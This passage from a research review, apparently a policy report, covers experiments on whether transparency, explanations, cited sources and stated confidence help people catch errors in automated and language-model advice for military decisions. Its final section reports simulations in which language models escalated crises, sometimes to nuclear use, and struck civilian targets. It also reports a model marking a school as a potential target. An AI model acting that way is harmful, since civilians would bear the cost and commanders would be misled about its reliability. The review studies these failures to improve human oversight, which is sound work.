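Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check a premise, such as a claim that the enemy is unlikely to be watching the ridge. The commander can accept that claim only by trusting the model's judgement, so it makes a great difference whether the model based it on evidence about the enemy or produced it to justify choosing the first road on the list.

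## Whether showing operators more improves their decisions

An accurate explanation of how a system produced its answer can still fail to help the person reading it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving people the same automated advice with different amounts of information about it. Almost all the military experiments used automation older than language models. The system typically compared two options, one of which was correct, so researchers could count how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

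### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments draw on a model by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, which later built COA-GPT. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Chen and colleagues apply the same three steps to what a display should show about an automated agent:

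- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why it proposes that action, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is.

A drone planner might propose a coastal route (level 1), explain that avoiding detection is the mission's top priority (level 2), and forecast arrival in 14 minutes with an 80% chance of staying unseen (level 3). Chen and colleagues think an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, which conflicts with the view that a commander must always understand the reasons for a plan. COA-GPT did nearly the opposite, reporting its forecast of losses only after approval.

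Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload because operators would have more to read, though good design could offset some of the increase. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should make people trust it less.

### Choosing between two unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the recommended plan wrong.

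Performance and trust both rose with transparency. Response time did not, and neither did workload, which Chen and colleagues had feared would increase. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was wrong more than a third of the time. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations at each transparency level, so catching one more would raise that person's rejection rate for wrong recommendations by 33 percentage points.

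Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of larger experiments on a similar task, which they designed in consultation with Australian Defence. The participant chooses the better of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Each mission weights these factors differently, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. Conditions marked on a map, such as rain, change the vehicles' figures. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B.

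The least transparent display showed how the Recommender weighted the three factors. The most transparent one added bar charts of its calculation, with a symbol for each condition it included. When the Recommender left rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and when it miscalculated the effect of rain, the chart showed the wrong number. Participants could find these mistakes by comparing the chart with the map. Some mistakes were too small to change which plan was better, so finding one was not always a reason to reject Plan A.

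Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, half with the least transparent display and half with the most transparent. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and participants had 25 seconds to decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people on 120 missions each, with 60 seconds to decide. Their less transparent display already showed the Recommender's final scores, but not how it had calculated them. The table gives the change from the less to the more transparent display:

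| | Tatasciore and colleagues | Gegoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% to 91% | 88% to 94% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% to 73% | No significant change |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds |
| Reported workload | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |

Gegoff and colleagues counted correct advice as accepted only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Even by this stricter standard, people accepted more correct advice with the fuller display, and did so faster and with less effort. But there was no evidence in either experiment that people caught more of the wrong advice.

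Suppose the students in the 2024 experiment face 100 missions and the Recommender is right in 75. With the less transparent display, they choose the right vehicle in about 82 or 83 missions (they accept 64.5 right plans and reject 18 wrong ones). With the more transparent display, they choose correctly in about 86 or 87. Nearly all of this improvement comes from accepting more right plans, as they accept about seven wrong plans with either display. Both results are better than the 75 they would get by accepting every plan. However, the same students chose correctly in about 83% of practice missions without any advice. The less transparent Recommender therefore gave them no clear benefit, although they were also less experienced when they practised.

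Researchers often summarise such results with a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, called sensitivity or *d′*. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With the less transparent display, *H* was 86% and *F* was 28%, which gives 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66. With the more transparent display, 91% and 27% give 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95. (Tatasciore and colleagues calculated *d′* for each participant and then averaged, which gave 1.81 and 2.15.) About nine-tenths of the increase in this calculation comes from *H*. A paper can thus correctly report that transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, even though they caught hardly any more errors.

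This improvement would help a supply officer who wrongly rejects good routes. In targeting, a display does little to protect civilians if operators still accept just as many wrong recommendations.

### Why wrong advice still gets through

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes a study in which people correctly accepted and correctly rejected advice more often as transparency increased. Tatasciore and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

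*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found faster decisions but no gain in accuracy, although a pooled analysis of the group's experiments found that accuracy did improve. The Western Australian results come from overlapping teams and variants of one task, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated experiments.

In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, half of the participants used a Recommender that was reliable in 65% of missions, and the other half used one that was reliable in 90%. With the less transparent display, participants who had the less reliable Recommender rejected correct advice more often. The more transparent display removed this difference, presumably because participants could see when the calculation was correct.

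But with that same display, people rejected only 65% of the wrong plans from the more reliable Recommender, compared with 76% from the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think people examine the display less closely when the adviser is usually right. The researchers did not record where people looked, so some participants may also have looked at the charts but not understood them.

The more reliable Recommender probably still led to fewer mistakes overall. If every mission with inaccurate information had produced a wrong plan, participants using the fuller display would have accepted about 3.5 wrong plans per 100 missions with the more reliable version and about 8.4 with the less reliable one. This supports the view that good performance can outweigh the complacency it causes, at least while the system stays reliable.

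*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports that more transparency led people to check automation less, without making their decisions more accurate. The researchers varied how risky each decision was, and participants checked the automation more and rejected more of its wrong advice when the risk was high. With more transparency, they no longer took longer over high-risk decisions. The researchers regard the saved time as a benefit. A targeting staff might reasonably disagree, because a display that makes people feel they can skip a check is risky if it does not also help them find errors.

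Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system detected when a participant's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but the warnings did not improve accuracy.

Another option is to show the information without recommending anything, as Fok and Weld suggested, so that people have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this on the vehicle task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, participants seemed to examine the extra information more closely, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This is evidence against withholding recommendations in simple tasks with a fairly reliable adviser. It applies less to planning, where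 a recommendation might stop a commander from considering alternatives that the adviser didn't list.

### Stating how confident the system is

Chen and colleagues' third level includes uncertainty, and the 2024 experiment tested a simple way of showing it. For 67 of the 131 students, the Recommender also showed on each mission whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students knew these words meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. Yet the students who saw the confidence ratings did no better overall than the others.

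Participants paid attention to the confidence labels. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, the figures were 87% and 74%. The labels affected how willing participants were to agree but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong, and the fuller display did not change this.

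The students could have used the labels better. On the highly confident missions, they were right about 88% of the time, but accepting all the advice unread would have been right 90% of the time. On the other missions, they were right about 82% of the time, compared with 60% for accepting all the advice. If all mistakes did equal harm, the students would have done best to accept the highly confident advice and spend their effort on the rest. In targeting, though, a 10% error rate would be far too high to stop checking.

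The labels might also have helped more if the advice they marked had differed more in accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots decided how to respond to ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and pilots who could see the system's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. Some did the opposite of any low-confidence recommendation, which worked well there but meant rejecting the advice when it was right.

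### Time pressure and workload

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. Participants caught fewer of the Recommender's errors when they had less time. More transparency mainly helped them accept correct advice, so it did little to help them catch the errors they missed under time pressure.

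Most military decisions take much longer than 12 seconds, even at the pace of the recent campaigns against Iran. But the vehicle task has only three factors to compare, while a target file can contain dozens of pages. Time pressure depends on how much of the evidence a person can check in the time available, so an officer with 90 seconds for a long file may well be under more pressure than a student with 12 seconds for three bar charts.

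The results on workload are more encouraging. Extra information did not increase workload in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, and it reduced workload in the two experiments in the table. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) likewise concluded in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that more transparency need not increase workload. Gegoff and colleagues think their display saved time because it used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text. Participants also had no second task, unlike most people in a headquarters.

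### Experience with AI and claims about testing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; published in a journal in 2024) gave people much less information about the adviser. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested.

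People changed their answers somewhat more often when the adviser was well tested. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. This rose to a peak of 25% as experience increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

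The curve shows who follows AI advice most, but not who follows it too much, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of 5 practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. There is some evidence that an AI background helped people use the advice well. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were right, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

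In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the algorithm's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the others.

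The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust and suggest that military education may be the cause. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so both advisers were right only about half of the time. An officer who reads a supplier's claim about testing could be misled in the same way, and would need the actual test results to avoid it.

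Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but that cannot isolate the effect of military training.

They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that cadets were no better at accepting it. This figure is probably too high. They counted participants as rejecting right advice whenever they kept their first answer, and the number of trials analysed (516 for the cadets) is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included. If so, many of these "rejections" would be cases where the cadet's first answer was already right and the algorithm agreed. The experiment is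 therefore better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

### Explaining systems that learn

The Recommender followed a calculation that a display could show in full, unlike systems that learn from data. In August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Explainable AI to make learning systems easier for users to understand.

A more recent project, RELAX, explains agents that learned by trial and error. Jeff Druce of Charles River Analytics described its user studies in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). The team built agents that performed well in some situations and badly in others, then tested whether explanations helped people judge when to use them. People who saw explanations answered more questions correctly about what drove the agent's decisions, used the agent more effectively, and trusted it more. Druce called all three results statistically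 significant but did not say how large the effects were or how many people took part.

The test of when to use the agent is the most relevant of the three, because a commander also needs to know where a system is weak. The increase in trust is not clearly a success, because these agents performed badly in some situations and, by Chen and colleagues' reasoning, people who understood the agents should have trusted them less in those situations.

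In a 2026 study, Pokorny tested three kinds of explanation on 135 military logistics professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States. A model predicted logistics risks with 83.3% accuracy. Participants saw how much each factor had contributed to the prediction, what would have to differ to change the prediction, or a range showing how uncertain it was. Conditions in the scenario were calm, degraded or contested by an enemy.

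How well people's trust matched the system's reliability depended mostly on the scenario. Explanations of how much each factor contributed to the output worked best in contested settings, while explanations of what would have to change to get a different output worked best in calm ones. The type of explanation had its strongest effect on people's satisfaction. An army that chose a type based on which one its officers liked could therefore pick one that does little to help them trust the system when they should.

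Pokorny's participants were much closer to real users than undergraduates are. But they were divided into nine groups of about 15 people, one for each combination of three explanation types and three scenarios, and that is few people for a result that depends on the combination. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any type of explanation is better than none.

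### What should hold for a language model's advice

Some of these findings concern how people divide their attention, so they should hold for any system that gives advice. Officers will probably check a language model less closely once it has been right for a while, and they will miss more errors when they have less time. If the model's output includes a high confidence level, they will probably accept more of its advice, including wrong advice.

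Many participants were students, but this does not seem to be the main limitation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite more realistic studies with experts, in tasks such as manoeuvring soldiers, controlling a nuclear plant and navigating a ship, which generally found that transparency improved performance. They also warn that experts often supervise a system continuously rather than just accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time.

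A larger difference is that the Recommender's charts showed the actual calculation behind its advice, including the mistakes. A language model's explanation may leave out what decided the answer, as in the three supply routes example. If people responded to a longer explanation of that kind as they did to the Recommender's charts, they would accept the advice more readily but catch no more of its errors. Nobody has tested this on the vehicle task.

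The savings in time and effort may not carry over either, because they came from graphs that people could compare at a glance, while a language model writes paragraphs by default. A staff could chart the model's figures, but this works only for the parts of a plan that have figures.

Rejecting advice was also unusually easy in these experiments, because whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right and a participant could choose it with one click. A commander may have no alternative ready, and may accept a doubtful plan for that reason. In the Western Australian experiments, participants learned after every mission whether they and the Recommender had been right, so they could adjust their trust. A planning staff may wait weeks for such feedback, or never get it. These experiments cannot show whether transparency would still help under those conditions.

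## Whether explanations, sources and stated confidence help readers catch a language model's errors

In the vehicle experiments, people could compare a chart with a map, but a language model usually gives its readers a paragraph, perhaps with some links. Researchers have tested how such paragraphs, links and expressions of doubt affect which answers people accept. Fluent explanations tend to make readers accept more answers, including wrong ones. Links to sources and arguments against the answer seem to be better at helping readers catch errors, but the evidence for them is thinner and almost none of it comes from military users.

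### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often people adopted Theta's answer:

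| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

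Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how reliable the model is and how much harm its errors do. If the acceptance rates stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, adding the explanation would lead people to accept about six more right answers and one more wrong one in every 100 answers. Leaving it out would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A difference that large is likely in targeting but not in most office work.

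Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but left them closed. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, and they spent about twice as long on the question. They may have done better because they were more careful to begin with.

Kim and colleagues used real links to mostly accurate pages, but language models' citations often fail to support their claims. Poor sources could do harm, because some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

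Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did when the answer came with an explanation. A ready-made explanation may therefore make commanders less inclined to question a model as they would a human adviser, which is a problem for the view that they should.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

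The researchers did not plant these contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that contradictions make readers more cautious. It is better evidence that readers often miss them, since most people accepted the answer even when the explanation refuted it. These explanations were under 180 words long. A contradiction between pages 4 and 31 of an operations plan would be much harder to notice.

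Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would be more useful for flagging possible errors than for confirming that an answer is correct. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a quarter of its wrong explanations contradict themselves, finding no contradiction lowers the chance of error only to about 7.7%.

### Written reasoning shown to readers

Written reasoning gives readers more to examine than a short explanation does. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether it helps people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each group of 25 saw something different with the answers:

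| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided arguments but not for the full reasoning, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right ones by almost 15 points, much like the fuller display in the vehicle experiments.

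Only the arguments for and against clearly did both. With these arguments, people judged correctly as often as with the full reasoning but accepted fewer wrong answers, so the arguments would be the better choice for targeting. This advantage is uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The difference of seven percentage points is therefore about seven judgements and could be partly luck.

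Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 57%. If a headquarters asked its officers which display was most helpful, it might therefore choose the one with which people accepted the most wrong answers. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

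The layout of a model's reasoning may also affect whether readers catch its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 and showed it in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. People picked out the faulty step in 95.5% of cases when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, but in only 57.1% when it first set out a plan and then carried it out. Yet more people chose the plan format as their favourite than any other.

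People also reported errors in correct reasoning more often with the plan format (19.2%) than with plain steps (7.7%). But each person judged each format only once, so the difference is about three people. They saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could reveal the error in a faulty one. A staff officer normally sees only one version and would probably find fewer errors.

### Stated confidence and the length of an answer

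A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability contains some information about whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

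In the first experiment, readers saw the models' usual explanations but not their internal probabilities. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers did so only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so most of the useful information in the models' probabilities did not reach readers. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

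In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Readers gave the right answer the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The evidence favours no real difference between the two. An officer who asks a model to elaborate may therefore become more confident without getting better at spotting errors.

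The wording of an answer can give readers some idea of how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then kept only those in which this wording matched the model's internal probability. Readers of these answers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

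Yet their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. A commander might have other options, such as sending a drone to look or asking an analyst to open the source. The experiments offered no such options, so they probably understate how useful an honest "I am not sure" could be.

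General warnings seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to Palod and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

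### Why some information helps and some does not

Fluent explanations mostly make readers more willing to accept answers in general, rather than helping them tell which answers are wrong. A model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the explanation is no evidence that the answer is accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging what they said. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

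A source or a counter-argument is more useful because it can look different when the answer is wrong. A reader who opens a page of population figures finds that Brazil has about half of South America's people, which obviously conflicts with Theta's answer. This check is also much quicker than looking up the populations of a dozen countries and adding them up.

Explanations appear to help only when checking the answer is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This agrees with Fok and Weld's maze example, where a drawn route is easy to check. It may also explain some of the conflicting results. Few of Palod and colleagues' participants could check a page of advanced physics, so they had little to judge it by except whether it sounded convincing.

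People often don't check a language model's answers even when they can. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people researched consumer products with either a language-model search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those using the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where its accuracy was low. Checking can also tire people when it is their whole job. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people miss models' errors, the evaluators and analysts reported overwhelming mental load, which may have affected the results.

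### Making people think before they accept

Some programs use what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can go on. A program may have users enter their own decision before it shows its advice, or require them to give a reason why the advice might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

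In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on plans, so their work is especially relevant to military courses of action. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that first produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

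The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises seemed ineffective or even harmful, so more prompts are not necessarily safer. Participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so their preference again didn't match what worked best.

Before showing the detailed orders, a planning tool could similarly ask an officer which assumption about the enemy a course of action depends on. This is worth trying, but an assumption about where an enemy will keep its reserves is harder to judge than one in a plan for summarising product reviews.

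Forced reflection does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Busy officers would presumably look for ways around such designs.

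Deciding before seeing the advice may also make a person more attached to their own mistake. Kahn and colleagues had West Point cadets identify each aircraft before the adviser gave an opinion, but every participant did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The researchers also discuss the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

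The time a check takes depends on its design. An officer who decides before seeing the model's answer has to do the whole task, so if a target file takes 20 minutes to judge, the model saves no time and serves only as a second opinion. Answering a question about assumptions might take two minutes. For 2,000 targets, the questions would take about 67 hours and the independent decisions about 667. A headquarters could ask for independent decisions only in the most serious cases and in a random sample of the others. The sample would also show how often its officers and the model disagree.

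### What the experiments can tell a commander

None of these participants used a language model to make a military decision. Kim and colleagues took their questions from facts in two children's books and paid everyone $3.75, whether or not they were right. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement. In both experiments, the model was right only half the time. A model in military use would need to be right far more often, so people may check it less closely.

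Officers also know more about their work than these participants knew about the questions, which could help them notice an error. Among participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with about 47% for those who thought they might solve the problem with more time. The first group was small, however, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than others at estimating whether the model was right.

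Higher stakes could make officers more careful, but they might also give some a reason to defer to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that over-reliance can come from trying to avoid responsibility for a decision.

Fluent explanations will probably make officers more willing to accept a model's advice, since experiments with very different systems and tasks have found similar effects. The evidence that sources help is promising, but it comes mainly from one experiment that used trivia questions and good links, so a commander cannot use it to estimate how many errors a staff would catch.

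A 2026 study of air operations included military personnel, but it did not test whether links to sources help them catch a language model's errors. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that runs without an internet connection, as secret networks require, and links its answers to passages in a technical manual. They gave four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual but not the assistant, which took the same test separately.

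The assistant scored 8 out of 10. Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score, but only one of the four analysts scored 8, and the other three scored 10. When the assistant gave only the letter of each answer, it finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 on average. When it also had to write the short justification that an auditor would need, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model's score fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its answers, although a difference of two questions is too small to prove much.

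The study measured the performance of people and models separately. Analysts rated the mental demand of writing a reconnaissance report by hand at 6.0 out of 7. The study did not measure how well analysts perform with the assistant or whether they trust it.

Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same analysts write a report with the assistant and rate their workload and trust. Those ratings will not measure whether the analysts catch the assistant's mistakes. The researchers could test this by planting wrong answers with convincing citations and counting how many the analysts accept. With only four analysts, each would have to judge dozens of answers for the count to be informative.

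## Whether test results carry over to a real crisis

Officers who catch errors planted in a model's output during an exercise may still miss errors in a war, where the model may make different ones. The case for trusting a system on its record, without understanding its reasoning, depends on how well tests predict its behavior in war.

Researchers cannot directly test whether results carry over to a real crisis, so they put language models into simulated crises and vary the conditions. The models' advice has often changed with the wording of the prompt, the language it was written in or the presence of a deadline. These changes are a good reason not to rely on a single set of tests, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model would do in a particular war.

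### Why a war differs from its tests

Suppose a system that locates enemy headquarters is right 95% of the time when a drone has confirmed the position, and 60% of the time when it has only radio intercepts. In the tests, drones confirmed 90% of positions, so the system was right 91.5% of the time. Then a war begins, the enemy shoots down many of the drones, and the remaining ones confirm only half of the positions. The same system, unchanged, is now right 77.5% of the time.

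The enemy can also lower the 60%. Once it works out that the system relies on radio traffic, it can put decoy transmitters in an empty field. Ordinary tests do not include an enemy who adapts to the system in this way.

The most important decisions are often the rarest. Testers can collect thousands of photographs of tanks, but they have no record of how a nuclear power responds to a limited nuclear strike, because none has ever suffered one.

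Secrecy also makes tests less like real use, because the most realistic test cases are in secret files that a force can rarely give to outside researchers. Outsiders mostly test commercial models on invented scenarios, without the documents, instructions and tools that a headquarters adds. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that a model with such additions may behave differently and needs its own evaluation.

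Models also go out of date quickly. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by the time Scale AI announced the test on 3 December in its post *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

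Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their responses when the scenario changed.

In both studies the models chose from a list of actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead asked five models to write advice to a president about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and scored the difference in meaning from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). Swapping in synonyms scored 0.08, and changing the meaning of a text scored 0.37. All five models' answers differed far more than synonyms or reordered sentences would explain.

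The researchers then removed the deliberate randomness and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, the rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, applied the method to the law of targeting. Three models each ran 30 simulated conflicts, playing six countries that chose up to three actions on each of 14 turns. Every model attacked purely civilian targets in some runs:

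| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Average number per run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

A run contained 252 actions if every country used all its turns, so Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the total. A tester who looked at a few individual decisions would probably have seen none. Short tests would also have missed the rise in expected civilian casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

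The list of actions probably influenced these results. Half of the 30 options were military strikes, and five of those hit targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, which no lawful planning tool would offer. There was also no human comparison. But newer models still have the problem. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that when the evaluation firm Vals showed Claude Opus 5.5 satellite imagery of Minab, the model marked the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 ordinary trials.

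### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

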